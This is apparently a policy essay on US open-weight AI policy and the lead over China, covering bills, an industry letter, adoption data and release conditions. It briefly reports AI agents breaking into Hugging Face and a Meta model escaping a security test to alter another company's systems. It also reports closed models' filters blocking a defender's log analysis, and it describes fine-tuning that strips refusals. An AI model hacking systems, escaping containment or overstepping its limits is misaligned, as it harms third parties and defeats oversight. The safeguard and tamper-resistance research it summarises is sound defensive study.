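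Officials may have preferred pressure to a formal ban. The Decoder reports that someone close to the government told Axios the real effort was more gradual than a ban but longer-lasting. It consisted of purchasing rules, threats of sanctions and public criticism of American firms that rely on Chinese models. Dean Ball of OpenAI had predicted a similar approach, which would create enough legal risk to scare regulated businesses away from Chinese models but not enough to stop the big cloud companies from offering them. Such pressure might win customers for American open models, but it wouldn't stop a Chinese laboratory from using or improving its own.

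### Congress and the White House accord

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Global Times reports that it would encourage the use of "qualified" open models in interstate and foreign commerce and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. Congress advanced the bill on 1 September, which could mean a committee vote or another step well short of becoming law.

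The phrase "foreign commerce" in the bill matters most for the American lead. The sponsors want companies in countries such as Brazil or Indonesia to choose an American model over Qwen. But once a model is free to download, its developer cannot offer it to Brazilian companies while withholding it from Chinese laboratories. The more strong American models the bill got published, the more those laboratories could benefit, provided the models were better than their own.

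On 29 September President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). None of these terms limits the publication of weights, though an auditor or a board might object to a risky release. Meta and Nvidia both continued to promote open models that autumn. Amazon and Reflection, which published or announced two of the largest American open models of 2026, were not signatories.

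### Encouraging releases and restricting chips

Chip controls are meant to make it harder for Chinese companies to train and run strong models. When an American company publishes the weights of a strong model, Chinese companies get a model they might not have had the chips to train, though they still need chips to run it and to train a successor.

In 2024, NTIA recognised the conflict between releasing open weights and preserving the US lead over foreign developers. It concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify restrictions, that openness had benefits abroad, and that the government should monitor how far open models lagged behind closed ones. The Biden administration followed this approach in its diffusion rule, which controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted open weights.

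The Trump administration responded by treating chips and models as separate parts of the same competition. The Action Plan called denying advanced computing power to adversaries a matter of "geostrategic competition" and recommended tighter enforcement of export controls and ways of checking where exported chips end up. It also called open models geostrategically valuable because other countries might adopt them, but its section on open models does not discuss what happens when adversaries download them.

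The administration has been less consistent about chips than about openness. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than China had been allowed to buy, to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received a quarter of the revenue. By late 2026 the Commerce Department was tightening its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Those decisions probably affected the U.S. lead more than any American open release in the same period, because American open models trailed the best Chinese ones.

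Promoting open weights and restricting chip exports have rarely conflicted so far, but they would conflict most if both policies succeeded. Suppose Chinese developers trail the frontier by eight months, an American open model trails it by seven, and Chinese developers need a month to absorb a release. The release doesn't shorten the lead, even though the American model is the best open one in the world. Now suppose stricter chip controls widen the gap with Chinese developers to 12 months, and American companies keep publishing models seven months behind the frontier. Just after each release, the effective lead is still eight months, so the release cancels the four months gained from the controls.

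The United States can have the leading open models and keep almost all of its lead if those models are only slightly ahead of China's. It loses more of its lead as that margin grows beyond the time Chinese developers need to make use of a downloaded model. The Action Plan does not ask any agency to measure the margin before an American firm releases a model, although CAISI already does most of the necessary testing on Chinese models after their release.

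On the day Xi's visit began, Hedlin wrote that surprisingly little attention had gone to what the government should do about open-weight models. He wants safer American ones to be a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes antitrust protection for companies that agree to regular open releases.

To stop a particular release, officials would first have to establish their legal authority. NTIA thought existing export law might provide it but left the legal question open. As ArentFox Schiff notes, export regulations don't apply to published technology, so officials would have to change that rule for AI or ask Congress for a new law. They could then expect a First Amendment challenge, and all of this would have to be settled before the company posted its files.

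## The argument that open releases strengthen the American lead

Federal officials have promoted American open models partly because they expect them to strengthen the country's position abroad. The companies that opposed restrictions in July 2026 made a similar argument. People who want to use the American lead to gain time for safety work think open releases let foreign developers catch up. Both sides can be right because they often mean different things by "lead".

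### Capability and adoption

A country has a capability lead when its best model is better than any other country's, and analysts measure that lead in months. It has an adoption lead when most developers around the world build on its models, which analysts measure by shares of downloads, of modified models or of the text that models process. Early in 2026 the United States held the capability lead, with its best model about seven months ahead of the best Chinese one. China held the adoption lead, with 70 percent of new modified models on Hugging Face built from Chinese models.

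A country can slow down and stay ahead only if its lead is in capability. A country that leads in adoption, for example with 60 percent of downloads, will lose some users to another country's models if its developers delay their next release. Hugging Face (2026) found that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Keeping an adoption lead therefore takes frequent releases, which a slowdown would make harder.

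### The July 2026 letter

The industry letter that Nvidia's Jensen Huang promoted during the dispute over Chinese models is mainly about adoption. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, the signatories wrote that American leadership would be judged "not by one frontier AI model" but by whether the country builds an open ecosystem that reaches every sector. They had in mind mostly domestic use, in factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. Shepard (2026) noted that they did not mention China.

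They asked the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also wanted officials to treat distillation as a normal technique and to deal with unlawful copying of closed models through narrower legal and commercial measures. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

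Microsoft organised the letter, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI had added its name by 26 July, according to *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (Semafor, 2026). By 3 August Microsoft listed more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. Some signatories, such as Mistral and Siemens, are not American.

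TechRadar called the letter vague enough to read in several ways, which may explain why companies with different release policies all signed it. None of them promised to publish anything, so OpenAI and Google could support the letter while keeping their best models closed.

Both sides had money at stake. Wider use of open models increases sales of Nvidia's chips, as Shepard notes, and of Microsoft's cloud services. Constantin argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stood to gain most from a crackdown on open models. David Sacks, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. That accusation does not fit Anthropic's published position well, since Amodei opposed a ban.

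Anthropic published Amodei's reply on 27 July. He agreed that open weights widen access to AI, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He also agreed that narrow legal and commercial measures were the right response to distillation. But his main worry was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the American ones, and he thought it made no difference to that worry whether American businesses used Chinese open models. Amodei was concerned with the lead in capability and the signatories mostly with wider adoption, so their agreement on much of the letter did not settle how an American release affects the lead.

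### Would China steal the models anyway?

Zuckerberg addressed the capability lead in the essay Meta published with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. He wrote that some people wanted American companies to keep their models closed so that China could not get them. He thought this would fail, because America's adversaries are good at espionage, a model's weights fit on a small drive, and most technology companies are not secure enough to stop a determined thief. Keeping models closed would leave China and a few big companies with the best models, while start-ups, universities and small businesses missed out. He preferred to release models openly, and to have leading American companies work closely with the government and its allies so that they could make use of each advance first.

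The argument depends on how often theft succeeds. Let *q* be the probability that a rival already has a working copy of the current best American model. Such a rival gains nothing from an older published model, so the expected loss from a release is:

(1 − *q*) × max(0, *G* − *D* − *A*)

With *G* = 12, *D* = 4 and *A* = 1, a release shortens the American lead by seven months if theft never happens, by three and a half months if *q* is 50 percent, and by 0.7 months if *q* is 90 percent. So by Zuckerberg's argument, a release is nearly harmless only if theft is almost certain.

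The theft must also be recent, because a stolen model falls further behind the frontier over time. Suppose a rival stole the best American model six months ago and has it running, and an American company now publishes a model that is four months behind the frontier. A month later, the stolen model is seven months behind and the published one is five months behind. The rival can use either, so the release has still shortened the American lead by two months.

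Nobody has published an estimate of how often model weights are stolen. The distillation campaigns are weak evidence that Chinese AI companies did not have stolen copies of current models, since a company with Claude's weights would have little reason to collect its answers through fraudulent accounts. A Chinese security service might have a copy without sharing it. American companies can make theft harder, and when Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, it cited better protection of its weights as one reason.

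Zuckerberg also seems to overstate how much secrecy hurts other Americans. A start-up can still pay to use a closed model, though it has less freedom to modify the model and has to send its data to another company.

By August 2026 Zuckerberg was emphasising adoption. In an essay quoted by Fortune, he opposed restricting foreign open models and said that American ones should be "the best globally". He thought this required removing what made it harder for them to compete.

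### Who builds on whose models

Hedlin argues that closed American models cannot win over every user, because many want cheap models that they can adapt and run themselves. In Hedlin's view, if American companies do not offer good open models, the rest of the world will use Chinese ones, and the United States will lose its chance to spread safer models.

Chinese models already lead in most measures of use. The table combines counts by Lambert and Brand, shares published by The Decoder, and figures from an August 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. All cover models on Hugging Face.

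| Measure | Date | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total downloads of leading language models since November 2023 | March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Share of downloads of models in their first year | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Share of new derivatives | February 2026 | 70% | About a quarter |
| Existing derivatives, by original developer | August 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen: 151,448 | Google: 82,506; Meta: about 58,000 |

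Total downloads of American models quadrupled in the year to March 2026, but those of Chinese models grew twelvefold.

The gap in downloads between Qwen and American models can look much wider than it is. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, which puts Qwen at more than 13 times Meta's total. But Alibaba counted downloads on every platform, including China's ModelScope, while the American figures cover only Hugging Face, according to CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. Counting only Hugging Face downloads, Lambert and Brand found 942 million for Qwen and 476 million for Llama by March 2026, a ratio of about two to one.

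Downloads are also a poor guide to which models people depend on. Automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds one download to the total. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), models with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83 percent of all downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent. The large models most relevant to the capability lead therefore barely affect the totals.

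Users appear to have moved to Chinese open models because those models were better, so publishing a weaker American model would not have kept them. Lambert and Brand report that the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one on the Arena ranking in December 2024, and that total downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American models in late July 2025. Several American companies released open models in 2025, so a halt in American releases does not explain the shift.

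An American model can become a common choice without being the strongest. By May 2026 the most downloaded model was American in four of the seven size classes that Lambert and Brand track. In their comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 19 times as many downloads after a week as the tenth most downloaded model in its class had at the same age, and 20 times as many after 180 days. A stronger Qwen model was already available when gpt-oss-120b came out, but the American model was popular because it was a convenient size and reasonably capable. Its release did not reduce the United States' lead.

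An American open model would need to be stronger to become the default for the most demanding uses. Lambert and Brand think a small advantage in performance can produce a large advantage in adoption, because users of open models tend to pick the best one. If so, an American model only slightly better than the Chinese ones could win many users while shortening the effective American lead very little.

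Some proposals would bring American open models much closer to the frontier. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set performance and safety standards. He also suggests that the leading closed laboratories sell American open-weight developers the right to train on their models' outputs. If this cut the release lag of American open models from seven months to four, and Chinese developers were eight months behind and needed a month to absorb a release, each release would shorten the American lead by three months. With a seven-month lag, a release would not shorten the lead.

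### What adoption abroad has brought

Adoption could bring influence in several ways. Companies that build on a country's models may also buy its chips and cloud services. Rai reports that Alibaba sells Qwen through its cloud platform to companies in Southeast Asia and Africa. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements that attract more users. Hugging Face notes that most open models still run best on Nvidia's chips, but that Chinese developers increasingly support Chinese chips. If Chinese models became the default, some demand might shift from American chips to Chinese ones.

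Open weights give a government very little direct control over foreign users, because nobody can take the weights back. Access to closed models can be cut off, as it was in the summer of 2026, when a brief ban, which Rai groups with American export controls, blocked overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Foreign governments and companies have good reason to prefer models that nobody can switch off, so the same property that makes open weights attractive also gives the developer's country less power over users.

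Leads in adoption have also been short. After Llama 3 came out in 2024, American models accounted for more than half of downloads and new fine-tuned versions. Many foreign developers moved to Qwen within about a year, which suggests that using American models had not made it hard for them to switch. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of the text processed by the most popular open models fell from 37 percent in January 2025 to zero that August. The French company Mistral rose and fell even faster; 58 percent of new derivatives were built on European models in January 2024.

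Hugging Face finds that people mostly use models made in their own region, partly because those models suit their languages. Several governments are also paying for their own models. South Korea named five companies to build competitive ones, and in March 2026 it announced a data-centre partnership with Reflection AI that would also bring American open models to the country. That deal came seven months before Reflection announced its first open-weight model, so the model's popularity cannot have led to it.

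The July letter gave no example of a foreign government or company that changed a decision because it used American weights. Download figures show that people abroad use a model, but not whether this has made any country more willing to follow American rules, share intelligence or refuse Chinese technology.

### Faster research at home

The signatories also argued that open weights speed up American innovation, because start-ups and universities can build on a strong model without paying to train one. This is true, but the model doesn't have to be American. According to The AI Wire's summary, most American open releases above 100 billion weights between January and August 2026 built on Chinese models. The American coding company Cursor fine-tuned its Composer model from a large Chinese one, according to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models.

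An American alternative would still be useful. Alibaba keeps its largest models closed, and other Chinese companies could stop releasing their weights. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that a Chinese model could contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker can use later. Open American models would protect start-ups and researchers against both risks, even if they were no more capable than the Chinese ones.

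A faster start-up sector does not necessarily widen the capability lead. The companies at the frontier already use better closed models for their own research, and foreign researchers can download the same open weights. Suppose, generously, that open releases made the American frontier advance 5 percent faster and did not help foreign developers' research. After a year the lead would be 0.6 months longer. It would take 20 months to make up for a release that shortened the lead by one month. The 5 percent is an illustration, since nobody has measured the effect.

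### Hugging Face and the case for defenders

The best evidence that open models help defenders comes from the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's security team had a log of more than 17,000 events to examine. The team first sent it to leading models through commercial services, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. These models included Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

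The team then ran the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that no attacker data or credentials left the company's systems. Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare for attacks by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but its account includes an embarrassing admission about its own security, and the company said it was not arguing against safety measures on closed models. The account is persuasive evidence that defenders sometimes need a capable model that will not refuse their requests. Sherman also concludes that a ban on Chinese models would have left an American company without the tool it used to investigate the attack.

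The case is much weaker evidence for publishing American weights near the frontier. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the logs despite being four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber tests. Closed developers could also solve the problem by checking who defenders are and giving them less restricted access, much as Anthropic gave its hacking model Mythos to selected partners before releasing it widely. They would have to arrange this in advance, since a company under attack cannot wait days for approval.

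Sacks drew a different lesson from the incident. He saw no reason to stop American models from doing tasks that Chinese models will do, and cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. Nobody has independently tested that claim. If it is right, American companies should relax their closed models' filters for such work, which they could do without publishing any weights.

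The signatories argued more broadly that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that openness lets many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where he feared that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He thought the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines had shown that defending against such a weapon could take years even in the best case.

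Defenders can move faster in software, because a developer can fix a flaw within days and send the repair to everyone. But GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox repairs that had not yet reached users into working attacks, so a capable open model can still help attackers until users install the repair. Hugging Face's experience shows that the same model family can help either side, but not which side gains more.

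The signatories are right that outsiders can study an open model more thoroughly than a closed one. But if researchers find a better safeguard and the developer publishes an improved version, an attacker can go on using the old one, whereas the operator of a closed model can update it for everyone at once. Amodei accepted that new training methods might make open models safer. He wanted mandatory tests before release to determine how risky each model was, whether open or closed, including Anthropic's own.

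### What the claims mean for a slowdown

Suppose American companies are eight months ahead of their Chinese rivals and want to pause for four months. To answer the worry that an American open release would undermine the pause, supporters of the release would have to show either that it gives foreign developers little help or that the pause no longer needs such a long lead.

Zuckerberg's theft argument would be an adequate reply if Chinese developers could steal each new American frontier model soon after it was built, but there is no good evidence that they can. The stronger reply for 2025 and 2026 is that Chinese developers already had open models as good as the American ones. That reply fails once an American open model is well ahead of theirs.

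The claimed benefits of worldwide adoption and help for American start-ups may justify losing some months of lead, but they do not remove the worry that open releases shorten it. A government could reasonably accept a shorter lead so that hospitals in Brazil or start-ups in Ohio have a good American model to build on, but it would give up time that it might later want for safety work.

Open models could shorten the pause by helping defenders prepare faster. If companies need four months to repair their software before a dangerous hacking model becomes public, and an open model lets them do it in two, a shorter lead is enough. This works only where the model helps defenders more than it helps attackers, which is plausible for some software and doubtful for biology.

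Hedlin also suggests that open releases could make a lead less necessary. If both countries had frontier open-weight models, he argues, they could make comparable promises about safety, and China would have less reason to see an American proposal as an attempt to hold back its industry. Xi Jinping has spoken for openness and against restrictions, as Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the industry letter. An agreement that slowed both countries would not use up any of the American lead. But the United States would have to give Chinese developers strong open models before it knew whether Beijing would agree to slow down, and it could not take the models back if Beijing refused.

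## Release conditions that would preserve more of the lead

Without banning open weights, the government or the companies could set conditions on when a model's weights are released and what the released model can do. Conditions can preserve only the months of lead that a release would otherwise erase, *G* − *D* − *A*. For most American releases in 2025 and 2026, that loss was close to zero. Conditions would matter for a model much nearer the frontier, or if chip controls pushed Chinese developers further behind.

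### Waiting before publishing the weights

The simplest condition is a waiting period between the day a company starts selling a model and the day it publishes the weights. If *D* is the release lag without the wait, a wait of *W* months protects:

min(*W*, max(0, *G* − *D* − *A*))

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the frontier by about four months on average. Suppose Chinese developers are four months behind, an American company releases the weights of a frontier model on launch day, and Chinese developers take a month to absorb it. The effective lead would drop from four months to one. Waiting one month to release the weights would keep the lead at two months, and waiting three would preserve all four. Waiting six months or a year would preserve no more, because Chinese developers would by then have an equally good model of their own. If they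 trail by eight months, as some private tests suggest, waiting could preserve up to seven months of lead that an immediate release would lose.

A country without strong AI companies has to download the Chinese models, so it gets them a month later than Chinese developers do. Delaying a release by up to four months is useful against such a country.

A required three-month wait would have changed little in 2026. It would not delay a model that already trails closed models by three months. Meta waited ten weeks before opening Muse Spark 1.2, so the rule would have added about three weeks. Reflection sells no closed model, so officials would need another way to decide when its wait begins, such as the date on which some closed model first matched Reflection's model.

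A delay before releasing open weights is more useful if someone uses the time to prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that, if the closed AI systems are aligned, a lag of about six months between closed and open models gives the closed systems time to warn people about dangerous open models, prepare and plan. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an American start-up that publishes open-weight models, proposes using the time to widen access in stages. The company would first give a limited group monitored access, then admit more users, then offer hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model on their own data while the company keeps the weights. At that stage the company can still watch for misuse and cut customers off. Thinking Machines, which sells hosted fine-tuning, thinks it captures most of the benefits of openness.

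Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests giving the weights of some of the strongest models only to verified users for approved purposes. Meta tried something similar with LLaMA in 2023, and the weights were on a public forum about a week later.

The main objection to waiting is that developers want recent models, so delay makes American open models less attractive. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 guest essay in AI Frontiers, warns of "digital feudalism" if concern about speculative risks keeps the best models behind paywalls.

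A fixed waiting period also fails during a slowdown, when the lead matters most. Suppose the leading American laboratories pause development for nine months while a six-month rule applies. A company could release the newest model's weights three months before the pause ends, and foreign developers would catch up to the frontier a month later, even if they would have needed a year on their own. The waiting period would have to pause whenever the frontier stops advancing.

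### Testing before publication

In July 2026, Anthropic called for mandatory tests of both open and closed models for cyber, biological and alignment risks. It welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Amodei's more detailed proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have a qualified third party test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could then block or reverse a release. For open weights, only the power to block would help, since nobody can reverse a publication. A computing threshold could also miss strong models that were cheap to train, as Kimi K2.5 apparently was.

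Thinking Machines has published an account of how it tested its open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran internal tests and gave four outside organisations early access. The tests covered misuse, harm to vulnerable users, help with weapons and hacking, and behaviour such as scheming or sabotage. The company also fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, because it assumed users would remove the refusals. Even these versions offered no help beyond what people could already get from other open-weight models, so the company published the weights.

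That comparison with existing open models is close to what is needed to protect the lead. Releasing a model no better than a Chinese one already on Hugging Face gives up none of the lead. But Thinking Machines compared only dangerous abilities. A model could pass in biology and cyber and still be far ahead of the Chinese models at writing code or running experiments, the abilities that would help a rival laboratory most. Of Amodei's four areas, automated AI research comes closest to covering these abilities.

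Testing would also delay open releases slightly. The White House's voluntary cyber review of August 2026 covers only closed models, according to Tech Brew, and gives testers 30 days of early access, according to Forkast. Giving testers the same access to open models would add at most a month to the release lag, and nothing if the company sold a closed version in the meantime.

Commentators disagree about whether to extend the review to open models. Tech Policy Press argues that it should apply, because Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems, and Meta's plan to publish the weights of version 1.2 was no reason to test that version less. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* replies that the summer's incidents involved closed models and do not show that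 every downloadable model should have to wait for federal review.

Open developers have reason to expect testing to be harder on them. If a closed company's model fails, the company can keep the dangerous ability and add filters and monitoring, whereas an open developer has to change the model itself or keep the weights private. This disparity reflects a real difference in risk, but it still favours companies that sell closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks see a danger of regulatory capture, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya also thinks restrictions on access may favour large AI companies.

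The reaction to the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July, suggests that it would be hard to design a rule that open developers accept. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the bill's full licensing scheme applies only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending, yet an early critic objected that a regulator could change the thresholds. thezvi replied that no law can address catastrophic risks and also let anyone publish any open model no matter what. Shared tools could at least make such a rule easier to meet. On 1 December, Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a free set of tests and mitigation methods that it built with Microsoft and others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*.

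The other common objection is that testing fails unless China takes part. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, but thinks Beijing might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. The objection is strong if the goal is to prevent misuse, because a terrorist blocked from an American model can download a Chinese one. It is much weaker if the goal is to protect the lead, because Chinese laboratories already have their own models, tested or not, and an American test keeps from them only what they could not get elsewhere.

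A failed test also has to be grounds for blocking a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework that required CAISI to evaluate each model but gave it no power to block a release, and that let developers go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Such a rule would ensure evaluation before release only if CAISI had enough staff to meet its deadlines.

### Antitrust protection in return for scheduled releases

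In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute proposed that the leading laboratories receive the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate on safety and against theft and distillation. In return, the laboratories would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute's scholars Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer argue that a main reason developers choose Chinese models is that American releases are now one-off events they can't plan around.

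Only companies that claimed the protection would have to comply, probably OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These firms keep their best models closed, so the proposal would lead to more and stronger American open releases. The lead would grow only if cooperation added more months to it than the releases took away.

A rough calculation can start from an Institute for Progress estimate, reported by ChinaTalk, which implies a lead of 13 months without distillation and about six and a half with it. If cooperation stopped distillation entirely and nobody published strong weights, the lead would double. If distillation stopped but a model trailing the frontier by six months were published every six months, the effective lead would range from seven to 13 months and average ten, three and a half months more than today. If the published models trailed by only three months, the lead would average seven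 months and fall to four just after each release, which is shorter than today's. Cooperation would probably stop only some of the distillation, so the real gain would be smaller.

The scholars say that the releases must be strong enough to beat the Chinese models, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property, and they admit that few releases would meet all three conditions. The range that preserves the lead is also narrow. An American model beats the Chinese ones if it trails the frontier by less than *G*, and it doesn't reduce the lead if it trails by at least *G* − *A*, so the range is only as wide as the absorption time, about a month. An evaluator could aim for that range by checking each model against the best Chinese one, which a calendar set in advance would not allow. Such a calendar would also have the same problem as a fixed wait if the laboratories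 used their new legal freedom to slow down together.

The laboratories may not need an antitrust exemption enough to publish anything in exchange for it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that several current and former antitrust officials doubt that an exemption is necessary. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". But Just Security reports that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other firms about security. A 2014 policy statement already gives companies some reassurance when they share technical information about cyber threats, but it may not cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. A company that only wants to share information about distillation might need no more than clearer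 guidance, which would leave it little reason to accept a publication requirement.

### Leaving dangerous abilities out of the published model

A developer could also publish weights that lack the most dangerous abilities. Training a model to refuse doesn't achieve this, because fine-tuning removes the refusals. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a training method that simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the model to withstand them. The researchers tested it with 26 fine-tuning set-ups in biosecurity and 24 each in chemical security and cybersecurity, usually for 500 weight updates. Most of these attacks defeated ordinary safeguards. The new method did better, but it was less reliable against techniques such as LoRA and against some learning rates not used in training.

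*TamperBench* (2026) later tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of attack and found that current defences of this type, added after pretraining, mostly failed. It also cites a finding that defences advertised as resisting thousands of steps held for only several hundred when outsiders attacked them.

Filtering the knowledge out of the training data works better than removing it afterward. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models pretrained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning. But a company that also wants a version with the knowledge for vetted users would have to pay for a second training run.

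Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between the research company AE Studio and Anthropic, get several versions from one run. They add small modules to each layer, one for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is:

core(*x*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*x*) + …

Each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the core learns from them only some of the time. The knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights.

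Their main test used a model with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and it barely affected general performance. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data, deleting modules removed more ability than filtering did. The modular model then predicted text on the deleted subjects only as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, while the filtered model matched one 85 percent of the way through. Since models improve quickly early in training and slowly later, even 60 percent leaves a good deal of ability.

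The removal also survived a small fine-tuning attack that used about half a million tokens of data. *Deep Ignorance* used up to 600 times as much. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

The largest model Roland and colleagues trained had 5 billion weights, and Muse Spark Open has about 160 times as many. Encouragingly, the gap between models with and without the knowledge widened as the models grew, but the bigger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could help with an attack, and they do not know whether later training would mix the knowledge back in. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. *Towards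 Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a variant for models that have already been pretrained. The developer moves the hazardous knowledge into new experts in a mixture-of-experts model and deletes those experts before release.

These methods lengthen the release lag for a single ability without affecting the others. They suit biology best. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge comes from particular documents, such as laboratory protocols, which a developer can leave out of the training data, though a capable model might still work some of it out. The methods suit hacking less well because it overlaps with ordinary programming, and Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to separate abilities that overlap that much.

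Removing papers from a model's training data would probably stop an amateur more often than a state, which can collect the missing papers and has the chips to train on them. It also can't protect the lead in AI research, which depends on coding and reasoning, because ordinary customers download the model for those same skills.

### How the conditions compare

| Condition | What it changes | Who would have to comply | Main objection |
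|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Longer release lag | American firms that publish near the frontier | Older models lose users to Chinese ones |
| Testing before publication | Stops some releases; adds up to a month to the lag | Developers of all sufficiently capable models | Harder for open models to pass; misuse continues through untested Chinese models |
| Antitrust protection for scheduled releases | More frequent releases with a shorter lag | Laboratories that claim the protection | Gives back months that cooperation gains |
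| Removing dangerous abilities | Less capability in chosen subjects | The developer, during or after training | Not proven at frontier scale; leaves coding and research ability in place |

A rule could instead tie publication to the best foreign open model. An American company could publish a model once CAISI found that a Chinese open-weight model was at most about a month behind it in each ability that mattered. By the formula, such a release would not reduce the lead. The rule would keep working through an American pause, because the company would have to wait until Chinese developers had nearly caught up by themselves. However, when American companies could publish would depend on Chinese companies' progress. The rule would also keep American open models from ever being far ahead of Chinese ones, contrary to the goals of the Action Plan and the Manhattan Institute.
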